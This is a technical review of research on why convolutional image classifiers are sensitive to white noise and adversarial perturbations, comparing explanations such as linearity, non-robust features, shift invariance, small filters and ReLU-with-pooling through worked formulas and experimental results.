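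Another problem is that trained networks are not linear around an image. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many regions of image space, but its slope can change from one region to the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a normal image and its fast-gradient version lie in different regions, and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. The result does show that the two images don't share a single linear region. But the number of boundaries along a path doesn't show how much the slope changes at each one, and if the slopes stay similar, small changes still add up. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the slope at the original image closely predicted the damage that attacks did.

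In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) object that the linear explanation does not cover some adversarial examples, which do not follow the local slope, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) describe the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted" but propose instead that adversarial examples arise when a network overfits and its class boundary ends up close to the training data.

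Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, can in principle give a constant output around each training image and still tell the images apart. Ordinary training does not require this. Consistent with this view, the later layers of Jang and colleagues' VGG-19 learned to suppress white noise when the network was retrained. Networks tend to be highly sensitive by default, but different training can reduce that sensitivity.

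### From errors in noise to the nearest adversarial example

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that worst-case and random failures have much in common, despite the ratio of 388 between worst-case and random shifts. They argue that a network's error rate in random noise predicts how close its nearest adversarial example is.

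Their argument starts with a clean image at a distance d from a flat boundary, beyond which the classifier is wrong. White noise moves the image in all directions at once, but only the movement straight towards the boundary can carry it across. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ per pixel, that movement is a single Gaussian number with the same standard deviation, however many pixels there are. The error rate μ is the probability that this number exceeds d, which gives

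d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability μ. For an error rate of 1%, it is −2.33. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, this implies an error at a distance of 0.23.

Distance here means the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixels. A typical noise pattern has a length of σ√n, which does depend on the number of pixels. For CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 inputs, the length is 5.54, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy. For a 224×224 colour photograph, the length is about 39 and the nearest error is roughly 170 times closer. The attack looks surprisingly effective only because people compare its length with the full length of the noise, nearly all of which runs parallel to the boundary and doesn't cause errors.

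The formula assumes that noise leaves the correct label unchanged and that the boundary is flat. To check the second assumption, Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and used a multi-step attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The predicted distance to the nearest such error was 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim at any class found an error much closer, at 0.024, so the rate of noise errors towards one class can't be used to tell how near errors towards other classes are.

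For noisy images, Ford and colleagues give a bound that holds for any classifier. If a share μ (less than half) of an image's noisy copies are misclassified, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that the median distance from a copy to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this limit, and any other shape puts errors closer. The theorem doesn't cover the clean original, for which the flat boundary remains an empirical finding.

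If vulnerability to noise and vulnerability to adversarial attack are linked, a defence against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network more accurate in noise, and that training on Gaussian noise made one moderately more robust to attack. Several published defences that had failed against attacks also did not improve robustness to noise. But an adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations without doing better in noise, because its decision boundaries were far from flat. The benefits also did not extend to every corruption. Under the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary one.

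Ford and colleagues also found a case of low-level sensitivity by accident. The public version of ImageNet-C stores its corrupted images as compressed JPEG files, which look almost the same as the uncompressed originals. Under the most severe Gaussian noise, an ImageNet network trained on Gaussian noise classified 57% of images correctly when the researchers added the noise directly, but only 10% when they used the compressed files. Averaged over all five severities, noise training raised accuracy in Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% without the compression, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% with it. The extra errors are hard to attribute to lost texture, because the noise had already disrupted the texture and the compression changed little that a person could see. Geirhos and colleagues also used the compressed files, so their results for noise include the effect of compression.

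Ilyas and colleagues point out that the link between errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples does not explain the errors in noise. It even helps the texture-bias explanation, which does not easily account for perturbations that leave texture plainly visible. If reliance on texture causes the errors in noise, the link implies that there will be adversarial examples nearby.

### The cost of shift invariance

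The explanation so far also applies to other kinds of classifiers. Unlike most of them, convolutional networks give roughly the same answer wherever an object appears in the image. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge et al., 2021) shows that this property, called shift invariance, can bring classes closer together.

Consider a linear classifier that must give an image the same label after any shift, where pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite one. Over all d possible shifts, each pixel value meets each weight exactly once. The average score is therefore

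average score = (1/d) · (Σwᵢ) · (Σxᵢ)

which depends on the image only through its total brightness. A classifier that puts every shifted copy of image A on one side and every copy of image B on the other must also separate their average scores. If the weights have a total length of 1 in the L2 norm, their sum is at most √d, so the gap between the two classes cannot be wider than the difference in total brightness divided by √d. The best such classifier gives every pixel the same weight and ignores where anything is.

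Singla and colleagues illustrate this with two images that contain no texture, a white dot on grey and a black dot on grey, where grey is 0, white is +1 and black is −1. A classifier that can use position puts its boundary at a distance of 1 from each image, and crossing it means erasing the dot. A shift-invariant linear classifier can use only the sum of the pixel values, so the distance shrinks to 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels. For a 224×224 image, that is about 0.0045. Darkening every pixel by slightly more than 0.00002 changes the classification from "white dot" to "black dot", although the white dot is still clearly visible. White noise can cause the same mistake because it also changes the sum.

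The researchers proved that an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network with global average pooling behaves the same way on this pair of images. When they trained real convolutional networks on the two dots, robustness also fell as the image grew, roughly as 1/√d. The robustness of fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every pixel, did not fall.

The best-controlled test on real images used MNIST. It compared convolutional networks that differed only in their padding, a border filled with pixels from the opposite edge. More padding makes a network more shift-invariant. The network without padding gave the same label after a random shift 18% of the time, compared with 98% for the network with the most padding. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to attack. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, ResNets were more accurate than fully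 connected networks on clean images but less accurate under strong attacks.

Comparisons between large networks support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence because the networks differ in many other respects, any of which could matter. AlexNet was the least shift-invariant of the ImageNet convolutional networks and also the most robust. Its predicted label stayed the same 78% of the time when images were shifted, compared with over 85% for the others. Transformers were less shift-invariant and more robust than comparable ResNets.

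Whether shift invariance reduces a network's robustness depends partly on the data. Singla and colleagues made two sets of artificial 2,000-value signals and measured the average L2 distance to an adversarial example. In one set, the signals pointed in random directions at right angles to one another. With 50 signals per class, the distance was 0.113 for a fully connected network and 0.033 for a convolutional one. In the other set, one class contained waves of odd frequency and the other waves of even frequency. Shifting a wave does not change its frequency, so it does not mix the classes. On this set the convolutional network was more robust, with a distance of 0.272 against 0.129. The researchers tentatively conclude that robustness falls because shifted copies of different classes can lie much closer together than the original images do.

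### Small filters and fine detail

A second architectural explanation is filter size. A grating whose brightness rises and falls once every 50 pixels hardly changes across a 3×3 filter, so a single filter can barely distinguish it from an even patch, whereas fine detail does change within three pixels. More generally, under the Fourier uncertainty principle, a filter confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a narrow band of spatial frequencies. *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024) proved that in a linear convolutional network, smaller filters put more of the network's overall sensitivity into high frequencies.

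To see whether the same holds for nonlinear networks, Caro and colleagues compared three designs. One was an ordinary convolutional network, which reuses small filters at every position. The second reused filters as large as the image, and the third learned separate small filters for each position. The researchers attacked each network and measured the frequency below which half of the perturbation's energy lay. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, this frequency was highest for the ordinary network. The pattern differed on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and the researchers attribute this to a lack of useful fine detail in those images. On grey CIFAR-10 images, the share of the perturbation's energy at high frequencies fell steadily as filters grew from 3 to 32 pixels wide, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks.

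The researchers then hid a faint pattern in every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class. A network could therefore classify perfectly by detecting the pattern, without using the object. The pattern was in the low, medium or high frequencies, depending on the condition. The table gives the test accuracy of three-layer linear networks.

| Filters | No pattern | Low | Medium | High |
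|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, reused | 42.5% | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Small, separate for each position | 42.2% | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Image-sized, reused | 40.1% | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |

The high-frequency pattern was a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one, so the columns can't be compared. But within each of the last two columns, the differences between designs are large. Small filters alone helped a little, but only the network that also reused them detected nearly all of the hidden signal.

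These experiments measured which frequencies the attacks used, not how small a perturbation could cause an error. They show which frequencies a convolutional network is most sensitive to, but a network could in principle be only mildly sensitive to fine detail and still be robust. They also make it harder to choose between the two explanations. Fine detail includes both hair-like textures and sharp edges, so small filters could make a network both favour texture and overreact to pixel-level changes, without either tendency causing the other.

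### Stripes that confuse three networks

Between random noise and a tailored attack lies noise with a regular pattern. Gabor noise consists of many copies of a small striped patch scattered over the image. Each patch is a wave that fades out towards its edges:

g(x, y) = κ · exp(−πσ²(x² + y²)) · cos(2πλ(x cos ω + y sin ω))

In this formula, κ sets the patch's strength, σ how quickly it fades, λ how fine its stripes are and ω their angle. Convolutional networks often learn filters in their early layers that look like these patches. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019) therefore suspected, in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, that the networks would be sensitive to this noise.

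They generated 1,000 Gabor patterns with random settings and added each to the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs, changing no pixel by more than 12 brightness levels. For comparison, they used 1,000 patterns in which every pixel value went up or down by 12 levels at random. The table gives the share of photographs whose predicted class changed under the median pattern.

| Network | Gabor noise | Random noise |
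|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 34.9% | 13.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.8% | 25.8% |
| VGG-19 | 55.5% | 21.0% |

The random patterns change every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, so their L2 norm is as large as possible. Gabor noise was at least roughly twice as damaging, though no larger. Unlike white noise, it concentrates its energy in a narrow band of frequencies and angles. Filters tuned to that band respond across the whole image, much as a linear score shifts furthest when every input change pushes it in the same direction. Making such noise requires no knowledge of the network, and the ten patterns that changed the most predictions in VGG-19 were also unusually effective against the other two networks.

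Co and colleagues also found that a network's sensitivity to one kind of noise does not predict its sensitivity to another. ResNet-50's predictions changed more often than VGG-19's under random noise but less often under Gabor noise, so a claim that one network is more sensitive than another means little unless it specifies the noise. The effect also varied widely between photographs. VGG-19's prediction changed under at least 90% of the Gabor patterns for a quarter of the photographs, and under 18% or fewer for another quarter.

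Gabor noise is not clear evidence for the low-level explanation, because faint stripes all over an image are themselves a texture. A network that relied on texture might well assign the image to a striped class or fail to recognise the surface underneath. Checking which wrong classes the networks predicted would be one way to test this, but Co and colleagues did not report them.

### Predictive but fragile features

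Goodfellow and colleagues blame the classifier for the vulnerability, as do Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who write that data "might be the wrong culprit" since higher resolution should make images easier to classify. Ilyas and colleagues instead blame the data. They argue that photographs contain patterns that do predict the class but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. A network trained only for accuracy uses these patterns because they help it classify images correctly.

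Their definitions make this precise. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image:

average of [ smallest value of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

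A useful but non-robust feature has a positive average value of y · f(x) on the original images, but a negative one after an attacker alters them. For instance, if the average is 0.3 and an attacker can lower y · f(x) by 0.5 on every image, the average falls to −0.2, so the feature now points to the wrong class on average.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building new training sets from CIFAR-10. In one experiment, they altered an unrelated image for each training image until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the training image. The resulting "robust" images contain mainly the features that this network uses. The researchers made a "non-robust" set in the same way with an ordinary network. The table shows how networks trained on each set performed on normal test images, with and without an attack with an L2 budget of 0.25.

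| Training | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary, robust images | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary, non-robust images | 87.7% | 0.8% |

The third row is evidence against blaming only the network or its training method. Changing the training images raised accuracy under attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, even though the network had no special defence and was trained in the ordinary way. This accuracy is still far below what adversarial training achieves, and making the images required an adversarially trained network.

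Another experiment tested whether a network can learn from fragile features alone. The researchers perturbed each image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs called cats. New networks trained on it nevertheless classified 63.3% of normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the new labels were random, compared with 10% by chance. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figure was 87.9%. In a harder variant, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet version, so the perturbations must carry real information about the classes.

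This would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since networks trained on similar images would learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images and found that adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images.

If they are right, the network often responds strongly to a faint pattern because the pattern is informative, and the response is excessive only by human standards. This still counts as low-level sensitivity, since small pixel changes alter the output greatly whatever cue the network uses. But it predicts that a network will be fragile only where faint differences help with the task, while the idea that small changes add up over many inputs predicts fragility almost everywhere.

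The definition leaves open whether fragile features are textures. If most were, this account would be close to a version of the texture-bias explanation. Clearly visible fur is unlikely to be a fragile feature, because a tiny perturbation cannot remove it, but some faint regularity in how the hairs lie might be one. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) instead suggests that many fragile features respond to small parts of meaningful objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. These parts are local, like the beaks and fingers that BagNets relied on, but they are not textures.

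Researchers also dispute how useful these features are and how much they explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, and questions whether it can. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that exploit fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of trained weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already conceded that such cases exist, citing adversarial examples constructed by Preetum Nakkiran that contain nothing another network can learn from. Those errors come from the trained network, and changes to the labels or textures in its test images would not explain them.

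## A spatial detection task without texture

Physicists at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne found that convolutional networks that classify photographs more accurately also tend to react more strongly to white noise. To explain this, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images containing only two lit pixels on an empty background, in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*. The networks had to judge how far apart the pixels were, or whether they lay in the same part of the image.

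The researchers designed the task to understand how networks lose track of exact positions, not to test the texture-bias explanation, and their paper never mentions texture. But the images contain no texture, so any sensitivity to noise that the networks learn must have another cause.

### Measuring sensitivity to deformation and noise

Moving a cat's ear by one pixel doesn't change what a photograph shows, so a good classifier should ignore the change. A diffeomorphism is a smooth, reversible deformation. In *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) generated random diffeomorphisms by adding up smooth waves of displacement while keeping the edges of the picture fixed. They set the strength so that pixels near the centre typically moved by about one pixel.

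To compare deformation with noise, Tomasini and colleagues use three measures:

D = average of ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² / average of ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

G = average of ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖² / average of ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

R = D / G

Here f(x) is the network's response to image x, at its output or in one of its layers. The deformed image is τx, the white noise is η, and x₁ and x₂ are two different test images. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. D measures sensitivity to deformation and G measures sensitivity to noise. Both are relative to the difference between responses to different images, so a network cannot lower them just by shrinking all its responses.

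The noise is as large as the pixel changes that the deformation causes, so R compares the two fairly. Suppose the squared difference between responses is 50 on average for two different images, 2 for an image and its deformed version, and 10 for an image and its noisy version. Then D is 0.04, G is 0.2 and R is 0.2.

Petrini and colleagues found that R was close to 1 in untrained networks, so these networks reacted about as strongly to smooth deformations as to noise. Training lowered R to between 0.01 and 0.1 in most tests of ResNets and EfficientNets, a later and more efficient family of convolutional networks. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, R had a correlation of 0.97 with the error rate on test images, and the error rate was roughly 0.2 × √R. By this formula, an R of 0.25 corresponds to an error rate of 10%, and an R of 0.01 to 2%.

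With fewer than about 1,000 training images, even modern architectures did not become relatively stable to deformation. LeNet, a small early convolutional network, reached an R of only about 0.6 on CIFAR-10, and its R stayed above 1 on the other datasets. In a fully connected network, R rose during training. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, concludes that convolutional networks are well suited to learning to ignore smooth deformations, whereas shallow fully connected networks can do so poorly.

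R can fall because D falls or because G rises. Tomasini and colleagues report that both happen in networks with lower error rates, which are less sensitive to deformation and more sensitive to noise. Petrini and colleagues found no strong correlation between D alone and the error rate, while Tomasini and colleagues describe a positive one. Both groups found that R predicts the error rate best.

The rise in G is surprising because noise of this kind, like a small deformation, does not change the class of an image. The pattern persisted when Tomasini and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with some noise added, which suggests that it does not occur only because the training images are clean.

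A high G means that noise moves the network's response a long way compared with the distance between its responses to different images. Whether this movement takes the response into another class, and so causes a mistake, also depends on its direction and on where the class boundaries lie.

### Two ways to ignore position

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of outputs called a channel. Because the layer applies each filter at every position, shifting the image shifts every channel with it. Spatial pooling then removes most of the effect of the shift. A network can pool without a dedicated pooling layer by learning a 3×3 filter with nine equal weights, which averages its neighbourhood.

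A network can also become insensitive to a deformation by combining channels. Suppose one filter responds to an upright ear and another to the same ear tilted. A later filter that adds the two channels responds to the ear in either position. Tomasini and colleagues call this channel pooling. It can handle rotations and stretching as well as shifts.

To separate spatial pooling from channel pooling, the researchers shuffled the connections between the channels of successive layers in trained networks, without changing any weights. Shuffling destroys channel pooling, which depends on combining particular channels, but leaves the averaging within each filter intact. After shuffling, R would still fall from layer to layer as before if a network relied only on spatial pooling, and would stop falling if it relied only on channel pooling. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, R still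 fell after shuffling, but less than before, so these networks use both kinds of pooling.

The filters also show spatial pooling. The researchers split each filter into spatial frequencies, the lowest of which corresponds to equal weights. When they trained an eleven-layer VGG on CIFAR-10, low frequencies came to dominate the filters in layers 2 to 6, but not in layers 1, 7 and 8. Shuffling also made the largest difference in those three layers, which would be expected if they reduce sensitivity by means other than spatial pooling. In networks trained on ImageNet, low frequencies came to dominate in every layer except the first.

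Photographs therefore make it hard to isolate what spatial pooling does to noise. The researchers needed a task that a network could solve by spatial pooling alone.

### Two lit pixels

In the first scale-detection task, a network must say whether the distance d between two lit pixels is smaller or larger than a set distance ξ. The correct label is

y = sign(ξ − d)

which is +1 for a close pair and −1 for a distant one. One version uses a row of 32 pixels with ξ = 11. Lit pixels at positions 5 and 12 are 7 apart and count as close, while pixels at positions 5 and 25 are 20 apart and count as distant.

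A deformation in this task moves each lit pixel to a neighbouring position or leaves it in place. The researchers leave a gap of width g around ξ so that these moves don't change the correct answer. With g = 4, close pairs are at most 9 apart and distant pairs at least 13, so moving each pixel by one position cannot move the distance between them across ξ.

The most direct solution is to slide a window of about the width ξ along the row and add up the brightness inside it. The sum shows whether the window contains zero, one or two lit pixels. If any window contains two, the pair is close. The network can then discard the pixels' exact positions in the window.

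The second task divides the image into non-overlapping patches of width ξ, and the label is +1 if both lit pixels fall in the same patch. On a row of 128 pixels with patches of 32, pixels 1 and 32 share a patch, but the adjacent pixels 32 and 33 don't. A network can solve this task by adding up the brightness in each patch separately.

Every lit pixel looks the same in both classes, so a network can go only by position.

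Tomasini and colleagues trained the architectures from their CIFAR-10 experiments on 1,024 images from the first task, with ξ = 14 and g = 2. As with photographs, networks with lower error rates were less sensitive to deformation and more sensitive to Gaussian noise, and R correlated best with the error rate. Architectures that did well on photographs also tended to do well on the scale-detection tasks. Within AlexNet and VGG networks, sensitivity to noise rose from layer to layer while sensitivity to deformation fell.

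Shuffling the channels made almost no difference this time, so channel pooling was negligible. In the VGG networks, the filters in layers 1 to 7 became nearly even, and R also fell most in these layers.

For a closer look, the researchers trained a simpler network on the row of 32 pixels. It had twelve layers, each with 1,000 channels and filters three pixels wide. After training on 48 of the fewer than 500 possible images, it classified every test image correctly. The researchers kept training it long after it had fitted the training images, with a penalty on large weights, to bring it to the solution with the smallest weights. The table shows the average filter in five of the layers.

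| Layer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0132, 0.0023, −0.0068 | 0.2928, 0.2605, 0.2928 |
| 2 | 0.0014, −0.0007, −0.0009 | 0.0039, 0.0035, 0.0039 |
| 5 | −0.0006, 0.0002, −0.0009 | 0.0038, 0.0032, 0.0038 |
| 9 | 0.0005, −0.0012, 0.0010 | 0.0021, 0.0016, 0.0017 |
| 10 | −0.0025, 0.0015, −0.0006 | −0.0013, −0.0008, −0.0010 |

Before training, the weights had mixed signs and no pattern. Afterwards, the average filter in each of the first nine layers had three positive and similar weights, so these layers mostly averaged neighbouring pixels. The weights are much larger in the first layer because it has only one input channel. When the researchers replaced all the filters in a layer with their average, D and G hardly changed for most layers, so the network had learned little besides spatial pooling.

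### Why averaging leaves rectified noise behind

Averaging suppresses white noise only as long as its positive and negative values cancel out, and a ReLU removes the negative ones. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ, this leaves a positive average:

average of max(0, η) = σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.40σ

The rectified values vary around this average with a standard deviation of about 0.58σ. Adding up A independent values gives

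sum without a ReLU = 0 ± σ√A

sum with a ReLU = 0.40σA ± 0.58σ√A

For A = 100, the sum without a ReLU is typically within about 10σ of zero. With a ReLU, it is about 40σ, give or take 6σ.

Rectification makes random noise behave more like the attack in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear derivation, because the noise contributions now all have the same sign. If a pooling filter gives every pixel the same positive weight, an attacker who raised each of the 100 pixels by σ would shift the sum by 100σ, and rectified random noise would shift it by 40σ.

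Averaging also weakens the signal. It turns a lit pixel of brightness 1 into a patch of A positions, each of brightness 1/A, so the pixel's squared size falls from 1 to A × (1/A)² = 1/A. Two images with lit pixels in different places have four such patches between them, so the squared difference between the images is 4/A if the patches do not overlap.

In a row of L pixels, the noise affects every position. Without a ReLU, the squared change after averaging is Lσ²/A, which shrinks at the same rate as the signal. With a ReLU, the 0.40σ remains at every position however many pixels the network averages, and only the fluctuation around it shrinks. Dividing by 4/A gives

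G without a ReLU = Lσ² / 4

G with a ReLU ≈ (Lσ² / 4) · (0.16A + 0.34)

In this example, a row has 10,000 pixels and the noise has σ = 0.01, which is 1% of a lit pixel's brightness. The table compares individual pixels with averages over A = 100 pixels.

| | Individual pixels | Averages over 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared difference between two images | 4 | 0.04 |
| Squared change from noise, no ReLU | 1 | 0.01 |
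| Squared change from noise, with ReLU | 0.5 | 0.163 |
| G, no ReLU | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| G, with ReLU | 0.125 | 4.06 |

The ReLU helps at first by removing half of the squared noise. Averaging then cuts the rectified noise to about a third but the signal to a hundredth, so G rises 32-fold. At a G of 4.06, noise changes the response about four times as much, in squared terms, as replacing the image with a different one. The same arithmetic holds for a two-dimensional image of 10,000 pixels and a 10×10 window.

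Tomasini and colleagues also find that G grows in proportion to A with a ReLU and stays constant without one. They derive this for large A, where the average of the rectified noise dominates and the 0.34 no longer matters. In their networks, the first filter averages a few pixels before the first ReLU, which weakens the noise but does not affect how G grows with A.

The example exaggerates what happened in their twelve-layer network. If all twelve layers averaged three neighbours evenly, they would spread a lit pixel about as much as a single 10-pixel window does. G would then rise about fourfold, by the formula above.

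### From a changed response to a wrong answer

Tomasini and colleagues do not report how often their networks misjudge the distance in images with added noise. A variation on the example shows how such mistakes could happen. Suppose a network calls two pixels close whenever the average brightness of some 100-pixel window exceeds 0.015, halfway between the 0.01 from one lit pixel and the 0.02 from two.

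Noise with σ = 0.015, once passed through a ReLU, raises the average of every window by about 0.006. A window with one lit pixel then averages about 0.016, which is above the threshold, so the network classifies almost every pair as close, however far apart the pixels are. Without the ReLU, the same window averages 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.0015, and any one window exceeds the threshold only about once in 2,300 cases.

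Subtracting a fixed amount would not solve the problem. If the network always subtracted 0.006, it would classify the noisy images correctly, but two lit pixels in a clean image would then average only 0.014, and it would classify them as distant. It could instead subtract the brightness of the empty parts of the image, which rises with the noise. Training on noisy images rewards this, unlike training on clean ones, which may be how Jang and colleagues' retrained VGG-19 learned to suppress white noise.

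An attacker could exploit the averaging even without a ReLU. If a window has one lit pixel, raising all 100 of its pixels by slightly more than 0.005 pushes it over the threshold. This perturbation has an L2 norm of about 0.05. Brightening only one pixel would require a change of 0.5, which is ten times as large and much easier to see. The factor of ten is the square root of the number of pixels in the window.

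The same square root appears in Singla and colleagues' two-dot example, where pooling covers the whole image and the attacker spreads the change over all d pixels. Their result also holds for linear classifiers, which confirms that such attacks do not depend on rectification.

Singla and colleagues also tested whether such fragility comes from the number of dimensions the data occupy or from a narrow gap between the classes. They gave all signals in a class a shared component and strengthened it, which widened the gap without reducing the number of dimensions. With 200 signals per class, a fully connected network's average distance to an adversarial example rose from 0.060 to 0.170. With the strongest shared component, the distance was nearly the same for 50 signals per class (0.181) as for 200. The width of the gap therefore predicted robustness better than the number of dimensions did.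 In the two-pixel task, averaging over 100 pixels narrows the gap between one lit pixel and two from 1 to 0.01.

### How pooling hides a small shift

The averaging that makes a network sensitive to noise also makes it insensitive to small shifts. How fast it loses sensitivity to shifts depends on the stride, the number of positions a filter moves between outputs.

With a stride of 1 and three-pixel filters, each layer spreads the brightness of a lit pixel evenly over its own position and the two beside it. The brightness spreads like the probabilities in a random walk where each step goes left, goes right or stays put with equal probability. After many layers it forms a bell curve whose width is proportional to √k, where k is the number of layers, so quadrupling the number of layers only doubles the width. Tomasini and colleagues take this width as A for this kind of network.

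Shifting a wide bell curve by one pixel changes it little because its slopes are gentle. If the curve has a standard deviation of s pixels, the squared change is about 1/(2s²) of the curve's squared size, or about 0.13 for s = 2 and 0.03 for s = 4. D therefore falls as 1/A².

When the stride equals the filter width, the windows do not overlap. A filter two pixels wide adds pairs of pixels and halves the length of the row, so A doubles with every layer. After five layers, each output covers 32 pixels and equals the number of lit pixels among them. A shift by one pixel changes this number only if a lit pixel crosses the edge of a window. A lit pixel that moves left or right with equal probability crosses an edge with probability 1/A, or about 3% after five layers. D therefore falls as 1/A.

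G grows in proportion to A here too, but because the noise grows, not because the signal shrinks. A lit pixel adds 1 to a single output whatever the window size. Each output also contains about 0.40σA of rectified noise, which is 0.16σ²A² when squared, so the squared noise across all L/A outputs totals 0.16σ²AL. Without a ReLU, the squared noise in each output is only σ²A, and the total stays at σ²L for any window size.

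| | D | G with ReLU | R with ReLU | G without ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stride of 1 | 1/A² | A | 1/A³ | constant |
| Stride equal to filter width | 1/A | A | 1/A² | constant |

If A grows tenfold in a network with a stride of 1, D falls to a hundredth of its value and R to a thousandth. The extra factor of ten comes entirely from increased sensitivity to noise. So a very low R, which is associated with accurate classification of photographs, can partly reflect vulnerability to noise.

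Tomasini and colleagues tested these predictions by measuring D and G in every layer of simple networks trained on the two tasks. The networks for the second task had seven layers with a stride of 2 and were trained on 1,024 images. Both measures grew or declined as predicted through most of the layers. In untrained networks, both stayed the same from layer to layer, so training caused the trend.

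The researchers tested G by feeding the networks noise that had already passed through a ReLU, because ordinary Gaussian noise did not yet follow the predicted growth in networks of this size. The measurements confirm that pooling lets positive noise accumulate, but they are weaker evidence that the network's own ReLUs turn ordinary noise into positive noise.

### Replacing the ReLU

If rectification is responsible, sensitivity to noise should stop growing when the network uses a function such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which gives equal and opposite outputs for x and −x. Noise that passes through tanh stays balanced around zero and can still cancel out.

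Tomasini and colleagues trained a network with tanh instead of ReLU on the first task. Its sensitivity to noise was much lower than the ReLU network's and stayed nearly constant through most of the layers, as predicted. Its sensitivity to deformation fell about as fast as the ReLU network's in the early layers. A network can therefore learn to ignore small shifts without becoming more sensitive to random noise.

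The two networks also differed in other ways. The tanh network took about ten times as long to fit the training images, and the researchers gave it a lower learning rate to keep training stable. Its filters in layers 3 to 6 were less even than the ReLU network's, so it relied slightly less on pooling. The paper does not specify whether the tanh network received rectified noise, as the ReLU network did, or ordinary noise. The flat trend fits the theory well, but the size of the difference between the networks is harder to interpret.

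Some functions lie between the two. Swish, which EfficientNets use, is

swish(x) = x / (1 + e^(−βx))

The activation function is a straight line at β = 0 and approaches a ReLU as β grows. Near zero it is almost straight for any β, so its outputs for small positive and negative values nearly cancel out. With β = 1 and σ = 0.1, its average output for Gaussian noise is about 0.0025, compared with 0.04 for a ReLU. Tomasini and colleagues predict that a network that uses this function will be unaffected by noise that stays within the nearly straight region but will respond to stronger noise.

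They suggest choosing functions that stay balanced over a range wider than the expected noise, but have not tested how this would affect accuracy on photographs. This choice would also do little against the attack that slightly brightens a whole window, because a change in the same direction at every pixel does not cancel out under any of these functions.

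## What the spatial task shows about texture bias

The scale-detection task is a possible counterexample to the texture-bias explanation. The argument has four steps:

1. The images in the task contain two lit pixels and no texture.
2. A network trained only on these images therefore cannot learn to rely on texture.
3. Convolutional networks trained on them nevertheless become sensitive to white noise, increasingly so from layer to layer.
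4. So reliance on texture is not necessary for sensitivity to white noise.

The evidence for the third step comes mainly from the AlexNet and VGG networks. The simpler networks provide weaker evidence because the researchers fed them noise that had already passed through a ReLU.

Tomasini and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and later papers on texture bias do not appear to use the task. Singla and colleagues' two-dot images could support a similar argument. Their review of explanations for adversarial examples covers dimension, data and architecture, but not texture.

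The conclusion is valid but narrow. It rules out the claim that only networks that rely on texture are sensitive to noise, whereas Geirhos and colleagues were trying to explain why networks trained on photographs fail.

### A cause that is not necessary

Networks can be vulnerable to noise without texture bias, but texture bias could still be the main cause of vulnerability in photographs. Photographs are full of texture, and a network that learns to use it may acquire a weakness that the two-pixel networks lack.

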